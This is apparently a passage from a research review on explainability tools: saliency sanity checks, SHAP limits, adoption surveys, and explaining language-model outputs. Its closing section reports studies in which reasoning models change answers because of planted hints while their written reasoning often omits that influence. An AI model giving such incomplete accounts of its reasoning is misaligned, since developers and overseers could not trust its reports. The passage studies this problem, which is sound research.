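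A network's design can also produce a convincing picture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. The gradient at each pixel depends on which neighbouring units are active. The pattern of active units stays the same across a plain area of the image and changes at an edge, so even an untrained network can produce an outline.

### Objections to the randomisation test

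Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail a sanity check because of the task. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and an untrained one may too, so similar heatmaps from the two networks could both be correct.

To avoid this, they designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than an untrained one. For example, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained one. Its heatmaps also differed between trained and untrained networks when the task was to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.

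These results show that guided backpropagation's output sometimes depends on the model. But Yona and Greenfeld rely on example heatmaps rather than similarity scores, and the method still fails on ordinary photographs, so a developer with a normal bird classifier has no reason to trust the method's outlines.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their explanations change in the randomisation test. They started from a conflict between that test and another, in which they blurred the image patches each method rated most important and measured how far the model's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient on the blurring test, but does worse on the randomisation test.

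One reason is that the randomisation test rewards noise. For two heatmaps A and B, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noisy maps have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero. A method that returned random numbers would therefore get an excellent score.

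The other reason is that scrambling the upper layers leaves part of the model's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the output cannot depend on the grass, whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful heatmap should leave the patch dark both before and after scrambling. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Suppose two equally large groups of signals feed into a unit, one group five times as strong as the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution will exceed it only about 6% of the time when the weights are random.

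Several of these researchers helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods that benefits from their argument. They acknowledge that their blurring test is imperfect because it shows the model unnatural images. But their point about noise follows from the formula and does not depend on that test. They accept the randomisation test as a check of whether the weights affect the explanation at all.

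Whether an explanation passes a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), fully randomising one model reduced the overlap between the top 10% of patches in its built-in heatmaps to 0.109, about what chance would produce. But the heatmaps were so smooth that their cosine similarity before and after was still 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found a similar conflict after scrambling the last three layers of another network. For one method, the rank correlation stayed at about 1.00 while SSIM fell to roughly 0.5.

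Researchers still use the randomisation test. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied it to a weather-forecasting model, and all the attribution maps had collapsed by the time the whole network was random. *Playing the network backward* (2026) included LIME and KernelSHAP, which use only a model's predictions. After the researchers fully randomised an image classifier, hiding parts of the photograph no longer affected its output, so both methods returned blank maps. The test is therefore less informative for these two tools than for methods that work backwards through the network.

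### What SHAP scores cannot establish

An explanation can depend on the weights and still not answer the developer's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit of this kind for any method that is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect.

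The theorem concerns what a model does when a feature changes near the current input. For example, three models might use debt as their only input, and an applicant who owes 20,000 is compared with a customer who has no debt.

| Model | Risk at 0 | Risk at 19,000 | Risk at 20,000 | Risk at 21,000 | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | +0.30 |
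| C | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0 |

More debt raises the risk in model A and lowers it in model B, but debt has a score of +0.30 in both. Models A and C behave identically near the applicant, but their scores differ because the models differ at zero debt, which is far from the applicant.

Someone who sees only the score must give the same answer for A and B. A rule that reads +0.30 as "rising" is right about A and wrong about B, and tossing a coin is right half the time about each. Bilodeau and colleagues express this as

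specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The two terms are the rule's worst-case success rates for the two kinds of model it has to tell apart. Their sum cannot exceed 1, a total that random guessing also achieves.

The proof needs three assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around its current value, the baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood, and the type of model must be flexible enough to bend in the required way. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition. Under these assumptions, the theorem shows that the scores alone do not support reliable conclusions. Increasing a feature with a positive score may not increase the prediction, and the model may still use a feature with a score of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that some entry criteria had no effect on the survival results.

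The researchers also ran experiments to see how often the scores mislead in practice, which a worst-case result does not show. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Crowdworkers in Chen and colleagues' study had the same difficulty when they used SHAP to predict the effect of a change.

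Despite the theorem, SHAP can still show how a prediction differs from the average, which is what it was designed to do. For linear models, attributions reveal the effect of a change, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. A developer can also test a change directly by altering the input and running the model again. If the output can't change faster than the input, Bilodeau and colleagues' formula implies that testing five random values of one feature would detect a 1% effect from a 5% change about 92% of the time. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 runs.

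*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit and checks the proof in the Lean language. If features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable across training runs and complete (putting all the features in order). For example, if a loan table again records duration in both months and years, one training run may produce a model that relies on months, and another an equally accurate model that relies on years. A ranking that puts the same column first for both models is wrong about one of them. Leaving the two columns tied avoids this error, but the ranking is then no longer complete.

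*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that the SHAP explanations for different types of model can differ even when the models make the same predictions. If a developer replaces one type of model with another, the old explanations may therefore no longer hold, even if every test prediction is unchanged.

### Cheap checks on an explanation

In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 15 of 34 respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Three checks require little more than rerunning the model or the explainability tool.

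The most direct is to change a feature and look at the new prediction. For the applicant with the 60-month loan, the developer would find:

| Change | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Debt from 40,000 to 30,000 | 0.60 |
| Debt from 40,000 to 10,000 | 0.50 |
| Income from 45,000 to 55,000 | 0.56 |
| Duration from 60 to 48 months | 0.54 |

This resolves the disagreement between SHAP and LIME. Debt matters, as SHAP indicated, but only below 20,000, which is why LIME scored it zero. Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which explanation is correct usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one prefers. But a developer who asks a specific question, such as what happens if the debt falls to 10,000, can get the answer from the model's own prediction.

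Trying 20 values for each of 60 features takes 1,200 predictions, compared with about 217,000 for the default KernelSHAP calculation described earlier. The developer should use realistic values and change related features together, since the model's response to an applicant who could not exist may be meaningless. Changing one feature at a time can miss effects that appear only when two features change at once.

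Developers can also check an explanation by repeating it with different random seeds. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that rejected a loan applicant with high confidence. One SHAP run gave the main reasons as the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. A second run on the same model and applicant gave savings, the checking account and credit history instead.

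Researchers ran SHAP on several types of model across four tabular datasets, using 100 background rows, a number common in SHAP's tutorials. Feature rankings often changed between runs, including the top feature, even when the scores moved only slightly. Rerunning SHAP generally changed the explanation more than retraining the model did on the larger datasets, while retraining usually had the larger effect on the smaller ones. The researchers could not fully separate the effect of the background rows from that of SHAP's random choice of subsets.

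Five runs will usually show which features have a stable position. If duration comes first every time while debt and income keep changing places, the developer can rely on duration's rank and treat debt and income as tied. Using more background rows can make the results more stable, but stable results can still be inaccurate. Hwang and colleagues found that condensing the background data into clusters made SHAP values vary less between runs, but the results could be far from those based on the full data.

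Repeated runs also help developers compare explanations of an old and a new model. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. In many of the tests, grouping ages into bins changed LIME's scores less than rerunning LIME did. Before attributing a change in a LIME score to a model update, a developer should therefore check how much the score varies between runs on the same model.

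The remaining check is to vary the comparison data, which changed both the signs and the ranking in the earlier loan examples. The comparison should also suit the question. If an applicant asks why the bank refused the loan, the developer should compare the applicant with people whose loans it approved.

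## Why ease of implementation shapes adoption

The work needed to get an explainability tool running, its implementation threshold, could explain why developers use a few tools heavily and ignore most others. Once SHAP is running, for example, a developer can repeat an explanation with five random seeds in minutes, but setting it up can take far longer.

### The parts of the threshold

The first obstacle is installation. *From Questions to Insights* (Roy, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) examines 663 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow about explainability tools, mainly SHAP and LIME. Some developers could not install SHAP in Jupyter notebooks or on the servers that automatically build and test their software. Others ran into conflicts with NumPy and pandas, two libraries that many Python data projects depend on.

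The tool must also be compatible with the model. One developer tried SHAP's tree method on a model that combined several other models, and SHAP rejected it as an unsupported type. KernelSHAP would probably have worked, because it needs only the model's predictions, but it runs much more slowly. Developers can often get around incompatibility this way if they are willing to accept the extra computation.

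How much computation developers can accept depends on who is waiting for the result. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025. One said a system could run overnight during development. Another said nobody in customer service would use a model that took an hour. A slow attribution method may therefore suit a developer studying last week's errors but be useless to a colleague with a customer on the phone.

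Default settings make explainability tools easier to start using because developers can get a chart without choosing background data or a neighbourhood width. But these choices can change the explanation, so developers may still have to make them later.

A developer deciding whether to start will also consider how to read the output and fit it into a workflow, although these steps come after the first usable result and so are not strictly part of the threshold. One Stack Overflow user could not work out how to combine SHAP's separate scores for each class. Someone who needs a single ranking for a weekly report has more to do after the first chart appears.

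### When set-up is worth the time

Suppose a developer at the bank is investigating a wrong prediction and thinks an attribution has a one-in-five chance of saving five hours of work. The expected saving is one hour, so the attribution is worth trying if set-up takes half an hour but not if it takes a day.

The answer changes if the developer expects more or less from the tool:

| Chance that the tool helps | Time saved if it does | Longest set-up worth accepting |
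|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 in 50 | 5 hours | 6 minutes |
| 1 in 5 | 50 hours | 10 hours |

Developers weigh how easy a tool is to set up against how much they expect it to help. A developer who is sceptical enough will reject even a tool that takes ten minutes to install, while one trying to fix a very damaging error may spend a whole day on set-up.

Repeated use also matters, because the developer sets the tool up once and can then use it on many errors. If C is the set-up time, r the time needed to run and read each explanation, p the chance that it helps and S the time it then saves, the gain from n uses is

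n × (pS − r) − C

In a hypothetical comparison, a harder tool is three times as likely to help as an easy one. With either tool, each explanation takes 15 minutes to run and read, and a helpful one saves five hours.

| | Easy tool | Harder tool |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 0.5 hours | 8 hours |
| Chance of helping | 1 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| Gain after one error | +0.25 hours | −5.25 hours |
| Gain after four errors | +2.5 hours | +3 hours |

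The harder tool is the better choice for anyone who expects to investigate at least four errors. But a developer with one error to fix today will choose the easy tool, and may never discover that the harder one works better. Developers also rarely know the chances of success in the table in advance. They learn them by trying tools, and they are more likely to try the easy ones.

A tool that is easy to implement could become dominant even if it is not the most useful, but it is harder to establish whether this happens in practice.

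### What 34 users said about their choices

The most direct evidence comes from Moshkovitz and colleagues, who asked 34 researchers and practitioners to describe a recent project that used an explainability method. The respondents gave these reasons for choosing their method, and could give more than one:

| Reason | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% | 18 |
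| Popular | 47.1% | 16 |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% | 10 |
| User-friendly interface for the end user | 23.5% | 8 |

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that ease of implementation drives the choice of tool more than rigour does. Eight more respondents chose ease than rigour, which is a fairly large gap for such a small sample. The counts for ease and popularity differ by only two, so the survey cannot show which of them matters more. The survey also combined ease and documentation in one answer, so a respondent might have chosen it for a tool that was hard to install but had an excellent manual.

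The question asked why respondents had picked a specific method within a class they had already decided to use. The answers may explain why somebody chose SHAP over integrated gradients, but they can't explain why another developer used no attribution method at all. The listed answers also didn't include suitability for the type of model or a request from a client.

The 24 respondents who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. That is more variety than one would expect if everyone had chosen the easiest or most popular tool. Perhaps ease depends on the project, since a method already in one team's software may take another team a week to add. Some respondents may also have been researching the less common methods, because 24 of the 34 were academics.

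Moshkovitz and colleagues left nine of the survey's 43 respondents out of the main results because they used only interpretable models, which need no separate explanation. Six of the nine cited rigorous research as a reason for their choice, and five cited ease. Seven said the method had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the other 34. Nine people are too few for a firm comparison, but their answers suggest that the preference for ease over rigour may not extend to everyone who wants to understand a model.

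### Difficulties after the first result

The 34 respondents reported more trouble with using explanations than with finding software to produce them:

| Difficulty | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 15 |
| Found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users | 15 |
| Had trouble fitting the method into a workflow or system | 13 |
| Lacked computing resources or data, or had other trouble with them | 10 |
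| Found it unclear how to choose the settings | 9 |
| Did not know which method to choose | 8 |
| Found no easy off-the-shelf implementation | 4 |

The count of four people at the bottom of the table may understate how often a lack of ready-made software matters, because the survey covered projects in which somebody had used an explainability method. A developer who looked for an implementation, found none and gave up would have had no such project to describe. If developers mostly choose methods that already have an implementation, the count would be low.

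Fifteen respondents checked their explanations against expert knowledge, 12 used a quantitative measure and four ran a user study. Eight did not check whether their explanations were correct. Five of these expected the explanations to be correct because they matched what the respondents already thought.

Despite this, 15 of the 34 said the method had helped significantly and 11 said it had helped moderately. Five reported slight help, one reported none, and two said the question did not apply. These ratings are weak evidence of usefulness, because an explanation that confirms a developer's expectations can seem helpful even if it misdescribes the model. The survey also did not measure whether anyone fixed a fault or finished sooner.

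### What developers ask for help with

Roy and colleagues studied these difficulties by sorting 663 Stack Overflow questions into seven types. The questions came from a July 2024 copy of the site's data. They also asked 52 people who had used explainability tools which problem most affected their use. About a third of the respondents were academics, and about as many were machine-learning engineers or consultants.

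| Problem | Forum questions | Survey respondents most affected | Median wait for an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the tool to a particular model or pipeline | 206 (31%) | 10 (19%) | 13.3 hours |
| Plotting | 199 (30%) | 3 (6%) | 8.7 hours |
| Compatibility | 135 (20%) | 4 (8%) | 6.7 hours |
| Installation | 54 (8%) | 6 (12%) | 35.2 hours |
| Performance and resources | 45 (7%) | 5 (10%) | 3.2 hours |
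| Disagreement between explanations | 14 (2%) | 19 (37%) | 7.5 hours |
| Converting or combining data | 10 (2%) | 3 (6%) | – |

The other two survey respondents named something else. The waiting times cover only questions with an accepted answer, and most questions never got one. Even for plotting, where developers had the most success, only about 40% of questions had an accepted answer.

Disagreement between explanations rarely comes up on the forum but ranks first in the survey. Roy and colleagues suggest that people must solve the technical problems before they can notice that SHAP and LIME conflict. This is plausible, and a developer who runs only one tool will not see a conflict at all. The nature of the forum probably adds to the effect. Strangers can recognise the error message from a failed installation, but conflicting rankings produce no error, and strangers who have not seen the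 model or the data may have little to offer.

Roy and colleagues conclude that inconsistent explanations are the greatest obstacle to trust and adoption, but their figures are less clear. Disagreement between explanations ranks first partly because technical problems are counted in several separate categories. Installation, compatibility, model integration, performance and data conversion together account for 28 of the 52 answers, compared with 19 for disagreement. The survey also excluded people who had never used an explainability technique, so it missed anyone whom installation problems had kept from ever using one.

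When Roy and colleagues asked 52 respondents what one thing they would change about the tools, 12 wanted easier use and installation, nine better visualisation and eight help with disagreement. Twenty-nine strongly agreed that better documentation would make the tools more accessible, and 21 strongly agreed that simpler configuration would. Only four considered the tools easy to use, while 24 called them somewhat difficult and 24 called them difficult or very difficult. The respondents were using the tools anyway, so a tool can find users without being easy to use, perhaps as long as the alternatives are harder.

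*Exploring the black box* examined 999 questions from Stack Overflow and two related forums and classified 38% as troubleshooting. Its data overlap with those of Roy and colleagues, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other. *Exploring the black box* also counted views. Questions about installation averaged about 3,700 views each, the most of any of the paper's 40 subtopics. Many developers with installation problems may look for an existing answer instead of posting a question, in which case counting questions alone would understate how common these problems are.

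About 94% of questions about incompatible library versions had no accepted answer, the highest share of any type. This kind of problem can return even after a developer has got a tool working, since an update to one library may break another.

### Popularity and ease feed each other

SHAP accounted for 67% of the questions in *Exploring the black box* that carried the tag of an explainability package, and LIME for 15%. SHAP also had about 19,800 stars on GitHub, where users can mark projects they like, compared with about 10,800 for LIME. More questions might mean that SHAP causes more trouble, but the other figures suggest that its users get help sooner:

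| Package | Share of package questions | Median wait for an accepted answer | Questions without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 67% | 15 hours | 70% |
| LIME | 15% | 44 hours | 85% |
| DALEX | 3% | 222 hours | 80% |

There are so few questions about DALEX, a less common package for exploring and explaining models, that its median could easily be unrepresentative. The difference between SHAP and LIME is more informative. A popular tool has more users who can answer a question and more old answers to find through a search engine. Popularity thus makes the tool easier for the next developer to adopt, which brings in more users.

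Moshkovitz and colleagues let respondents choose "easy" and "popular" as separate reasons, but ease and popularity may each be partly a result of the other. The waiting times don't prove that SHAP's popularity got questions about it answered sooner, because those questions may have been easier to answer. Nearly half of the questions about LIME concerned errors in choosing, configuring or using models, compared with 12% for SHAP, and solving such problems may require details that only the person asking knows.

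Developers also have to know that a tool exists before they can judge how easy it is to implement. Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, concluded from ten interviews that practitioners did not use training data attribution because it was not well known. Difficulty of implementation might explain why only one of the organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' study had deployed influence functions, which are slow to compute. But the method also kept returning the same few unusual drivers, so a faster version might have been just as unpopular.

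### Fit with the model and the data

SHAP may owe part of its success to the kind of model many developers build. In a sample of SHAP questions from *Exploring the black box*, half concerned general tasks such as classification and regression, while 11% concerned images and 10% language. Scores for columns such as income and debt are easier to use than scores for single pixels, as the driver-video case showed.

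The installation command is the same in all these fields, so the difference could indicate that usefulness matters more than ease of set-up. But the shares also depend on how many forum users work with each kind of data, which the paper does not report. Usefulness and ease are also hard to separate for tabular data. Decision trees are common models for tables, and TreeSHAP is fast on them, so developers get a more meaningful result with less computation. Attention weights require even less extra computation because a transformer already produces them, which may be why developers in the study by Nguyen and colleagues used them despite their weakness as explanations.

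### Customers and regulators

Some developers use explanations because other people want them, and strong enough demand can make even a difficult tool worthwhile. Habiba and colleagues found that practitioners tailored their approach when explaining a system to stakeholders. Tailoring takes extra work, so ease of implementation can't be the only reason they do it.

Evite and colleagues interviewed someone who had worked on a credit model at a bank in Asia. The model used unusual inputs, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. The interviewee showed SHAP plots to the business team, who were used to regression coefficients and could not understand them. SHAP may have been easy to run, but its output became usable only after the data scientists had sorted the features by hand into those whose effect on the prediction was linear, inverse or complex. The bank adopted the model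 and expanded its credit card base by 40%.

Regulation can also create demand for explainability. A consultant who certifies AI systems told Evite and colleagues that a financial system without explainability would not get approval. Most interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions, and cost and speed as secondary constraints. Where compliance is a precondition, the law may determine whether a company has to provide explanations, and ease of implementation may affect only which tool it uses.

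However, strict rules do not necessarily increase the use of SHAP. Two interviewees said European banking authorities did not allow black-box models, such as neural networks, to make decisions. A bank that responds by using a simple scorecard has less need for post-hoc explanations. The sample was mostly European, and the researchers note that regulation may have shaped participants' views more than it would elsewhere. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' mostly academic sample, only three of 34 respondents said compliance was a goal of their explanations.

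According to *Exploring the black box*, forum questions began to rise strongly in early 2019. The paper links this rise to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, and to the launch of the SHAP package, which it dates to January 2019. A new legal duty and a convenient new tool would both increase the number of questions, and these arrived so close together that the timing can't show which had the larger effect. The January 2019 date is also doubtful as a starting point, because Lundberg and Lee had already introduced SHAP in 2017.

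### Doubts about usefulness

Making a tool easier to implement will not persuade developers to use it if they expect no benefit from it. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (Weber, 2025) examined these expectations in three online surveys.

In one study, 116 people rated how much they wanted explanations for 14 kinds of software, nine of which relied on AI. Participants with a background in computer science were less interested than others in explanations of ordinary software, such as web browsers, but they wanted explanations of the AI systems about as much as everyone else. Technical knowledge apparently helps people understand a browser more than it helps them understand a trained model.

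In the second survey, 17 computer science students and professionals gave their views on SHAP and LIME after seeing a short introduction and an example. About half considered the tools helpful, and the rest saw no immediate benefit. Two-thirds thought the tools would not help them judge how far to trust a system. Half of the more experienced participants saw at least some value in the tools for finding faults and the other half were neutral, while the less experienced participants ranged from uncertain to sceptical.

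These participants could form an opinion without installing anything, so difficulty with implementation did not cause their scepticism. Effort may still partly explain it, because the less experienced participants also found the output harder to understand. The survey shows that such doubts exist, but with 17 participants it is too small to show how common they are among developers.

People sometimes use explainability tools despite having doubts about them. Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists, who mentioned SHAP and LIME more often than any other method, but only four said that their methods met their goals. Teams may keep using an unsatisfactory tool because it is convenient, because clients ask for it by name, or because nobody on the team knows a better one.

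### The missing experiment

None of the surveys, interviews or forum studies can show that ease itself changes adoption, because none varies ease while keeping usefulness the same. SHAP and influence functions, for example, differ in speed, but also in what they explain, how many people know them and how much help is available online.

Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) came closest to a controlled test of how ease of implementation affects adoption, but they varied policy rather than ease. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, they ran two experiments with 194 participants in a graduate course on building machine-learning systems. Participants received a neural network trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs, and had about eight hours to design explanations for people such as nurses and patients.

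In the first experiment, participants received policies on explanations that differed in detail and stated purpose. These differences had little effect, and participants often ignored the policy. In the second, stricter enforcement made participants comply more closely with the formal requirements, but most of the explanations remained unsuitable for patients and medical staff. Regulation may therefore lead developers to produce explanations without making them useful.

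The participants mostly used methods that were readily available in libraries: 63% used Anchors, 19% used LIME and 8% used SHAP. Anchors searches for a part of the input that is enough to keep the prediction almost unchanged. It is much less prominent than SHAP in the surveys and on the forums, but the course had taught Anchors and LIME, so recent training seems to have mattered more than general popularity.

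Even this does not isolate the effect of ease, because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to an easy or a difficult version of a tool. Practising with a tool makes it quicker to use but also more familiar, and students may assume that their teachers recommend it. Anchors may also have suited the eye photographs better.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether easier set-up increases use. Half of a company's teams, chosen at random, would find SHAP charts in their usual test reports. The other teams would get the same version of SHAP with a manual and have to install and configure it themselves. Researchers would count how often each group consulted the charts over several months. If the first group consulted them much more, the difference in set-up would be a convincing explanation, because the charts would be equally informative in both groups.

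Software updates sometimes create a rougher version of this experiment. When the transformers library made faster attention functions the default, developers had to change a setting to get attention weights that were previously available without it, though the weights were as informative as before. Counting how many public projects requested them before and after the change would give some idea of how the extra step affected use, although newer and larger models were also changing what developers needed.

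Until somebody runs such a test, the evidence supports the modest claim that ease of implementation probably influences which tool developers try once they know about several and want an explanation. It is much less clear that ease determines whether they want an explanation.

### Easy to adopt, hard to benefit from

Weber's third survey shows that a working explainability tool may achieve little. Weber gave 21 people SHAP and LIME explanations of a model trained on California housing data and asked them whether the system worked as intended. Fourteen were computer science students, and the rest were developers, data scientists and researchers.

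Weber had planted two faults in one version of the data. The first changed the median income in a quarter of the records with house values above 200,000. The second swapped the labels for longitude, one of the most important features, and the number of households, one of the least important. The charts therefore made latitude look important and longitude almost irrelevant, which should seem odd because it takes both to specify a location.

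Only two participants found a fault using SHAP, and only one using LIME. Participants were still confident in the model overall and found the explanations plausible. Many were inexperienced, so professionals who knew the data might have done better. But neither installation problems nor a lack of belief in the tools could explain why so few found faults.

*More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar gap in a real project at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre. A neural network predicted whether Python files contained machine-learning code, so that cybersecurity analysts could decide which files needed more testing. The researchers built SHAP and LIME into a web application, which highlighted the words that supported or contradicted each prediction.

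By the usual measure, this adoption was successful. The researchers got both tools working with the model, and analysts could see the output without installing anything. The classifier also had a problem that the explanations could address. It gave a file named `uses_np_no_ml.py` an 87.4% chance of containing machine learning, though the name suggests that the file only used NumPy, the numerical library. The researchers observed that the classifier treated NumPy as a sign of machine learning.

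The analysts nevertheless struggled with the highlighting. SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong support for a prediction while LIME marked the same word as strong evidence against it. Suh and colleagues had hoped that using both tools would make the explanations more robust, but the conflicts confused people. Checking the highlighted words in every file was also a burden, and the analysts wanted a higher-level account that would interrupt their work as little as possible.

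The researchers based these observations on demonstrations to analysts and other stakeholders, without a formal evaluation. They did not measure whether the highlighting changed how many mistakes the analysts caught. The analysts were users of the system, so their difficulties do not show that the model's developers would have found the same output useless.

One user asked whether the model should be using words like `def` and `print`, which are common in ordinary Python code and so aren't good signs of machine learning. A developer could have acted on this question by replacing the words, running the classifier again and, if the predictions changed, looking for the cause in the training files. The analysts couldn't do this. Some of them expected SHAP and LIME to retrain the model and correct its mistakes automatically, which neither tool can do.

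## Explaining the outputs of large language models during development

A large language model computes each token of its output from the prompt and the tokens it has already produced. A developer who wants to know why the model wrote a wrong sentence therefore has many predictions to explain, whereas the bank's loan model returns only one number for each applicant.

### Why tools built for classifiers fit poorly

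For a prompt x and an answer with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the model's log-probability for the whole answer is

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term in the sum is a separate prediction with its own attribution. A 1,500-token prompt and a 60-token answer produce 90,000 scores for the prompt, plus 1,770 for the influence of earlier answer tokens on later ones. Adding up the scores over the answer gives one score per prompt token, but this mixes the scores for the decisive word with those for words like "the" that would have followed anyway.

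The computation is also expensive. KernelSHAP defaults to 5,048 samples for 1,500 features, and each sample is another prompt of about 1,500 tokens. One explanation would therefore take about 7.6 million tokens, or about $15 at $2 per million. If the developer treats three retrieved documents as the features, there are only eight combinations to try and the cost falls to about two cents, but the result shows only which document mattered, not which sentence.

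Many developers can use a model only through a paid API, without access to its weights or gradients. KernelSHAP can still work if the API returns the probability of a given answer. If the API returns only text, the developer has to run each altered prompt several times and count how often the answer changes.

The language-processing specialists whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said the usual attribution methods were infeasible for large language models. They wanted the existing software, which covers a fixed set of classification tasks, to handle text generation. Some complained that nobody was maintaining the libraries they needed.

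### A wrong answer about a loan fee

Suppose the bank has a system that answers employees' questions from its documents. An employee asks whether a customer can repay a 60-month loan early without a fee, and the system outputs "No fee applies." But under the bank's 2026 terms, early repayment of a loan longer than 48 months incurs a 1% fee. The system had retrieved three texts: the 2026 terms, the 2023 terms, under which early repayment was free, and a note in the customer's file saying the customer was tired of paying fees.

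The developer can look for the cause in five places:

| What to inspect | Access needed | What it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and retrieved text | The application's own data | Whether the 2026 terms reached the model |
| Step log | Logging code or a tracing service | Which search brought in the 2023 terms |
| Written reasoning | A model that returns its reasoning | Which terms the reasoning relies on |
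| Token attributions | Answer probabilities or the model's weights | Which words made "No fee" more likely |
| Internal features and circuits | Weights and a trained analysis tool | Which internal signals affect the answer |

### Starting with the prompt and the log

The prompt is an exact record of what the model received, provided the developer saves the final version, after the software has filled in its templates and cut anything too long. It can't show which parts the model used. To find that out, the developer can remove one text at a time and ask again. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so each version needs several runs. The results might be:

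| Texts in the prompt | Wrong answers in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| All three | 16 |
| Without the 2023 terms | 3 |
| Without the customer's note | 15 |
| Without the 2026 terms | 20 |

The old terms cause most of the errors, and the bank can fix this by removing outdated documents from the search. The one-error difference for the note could easily be due to chance. Removing one text at a time can miss a cause when two texts contain the same mistake, because the model can still get it from the other.

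The step log records the search query, the documents it returned, their ranking and any calls to other software before the model wrote its answer. If the 2026 terms had ranked fourth in a search that passed only three documents to the model, the developer would see this in the log and have no reason to examine the model. Beekman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, likewise notes that failures can come from retrieval, prompt routing or processing after the model has finished.

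Developers can write such logs themselves or use a tracing platform such as LangSmith. Agents may take dozens of steps, which makes their logs harder to read. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) describes a system that turns the logs of coding agents into structured explanations. In its evaluation with people, these explanations did better than those from a general-purpose language model. An explanation can be wrong even when the log is right, so developers should check it against the recorded steps.

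### Does written reasoning disclose what drove the answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it with almost no set-up if the model returns it, though some paid services provide only a summary or nothing. In the loan case, the chain of thought might include the claim that early repayment is free under the 2023 terms, which would help the developer find the fault quickly. But the chain of thought is also an output of the model, and it may leave out what changed the answer.

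To test whether a model's reasoning acknowledges what influenced its answer, researchers usually add a hint to the prompt. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. The hints included a user's opinion about the answer and information hidden in the question's metadata. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Young then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

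The rate at which models acknowledged a hint that had influenced their answer ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier Anthropic study using the same kinds of hint found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size, so a developer can't assume that a larger model gives a fuller account of its reasoning.

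Small differences between models mean little, because the result depends on who or what judges the reasoning. Young reports that three classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For hints based on a user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more than expected by chance.

A developer who sees only the final answer is likely to miss many hints that the reasoning would have shown. In a keyword count, words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a follow-up, distinguishes this kind of acknowledgment from faithfulness, since a text can mention a hint with no indication that it affected the answer.

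When a system answers questions about documents, misleading information often comes from the retrieved text rather than the user's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this difference on 15 open-weight models. They wrote 100 scenarios in which a user's preference could affect the answer, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. The preference appeared in identical wording in either the user's message or a tool's output. It was either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw material, such as emails and personal notes.

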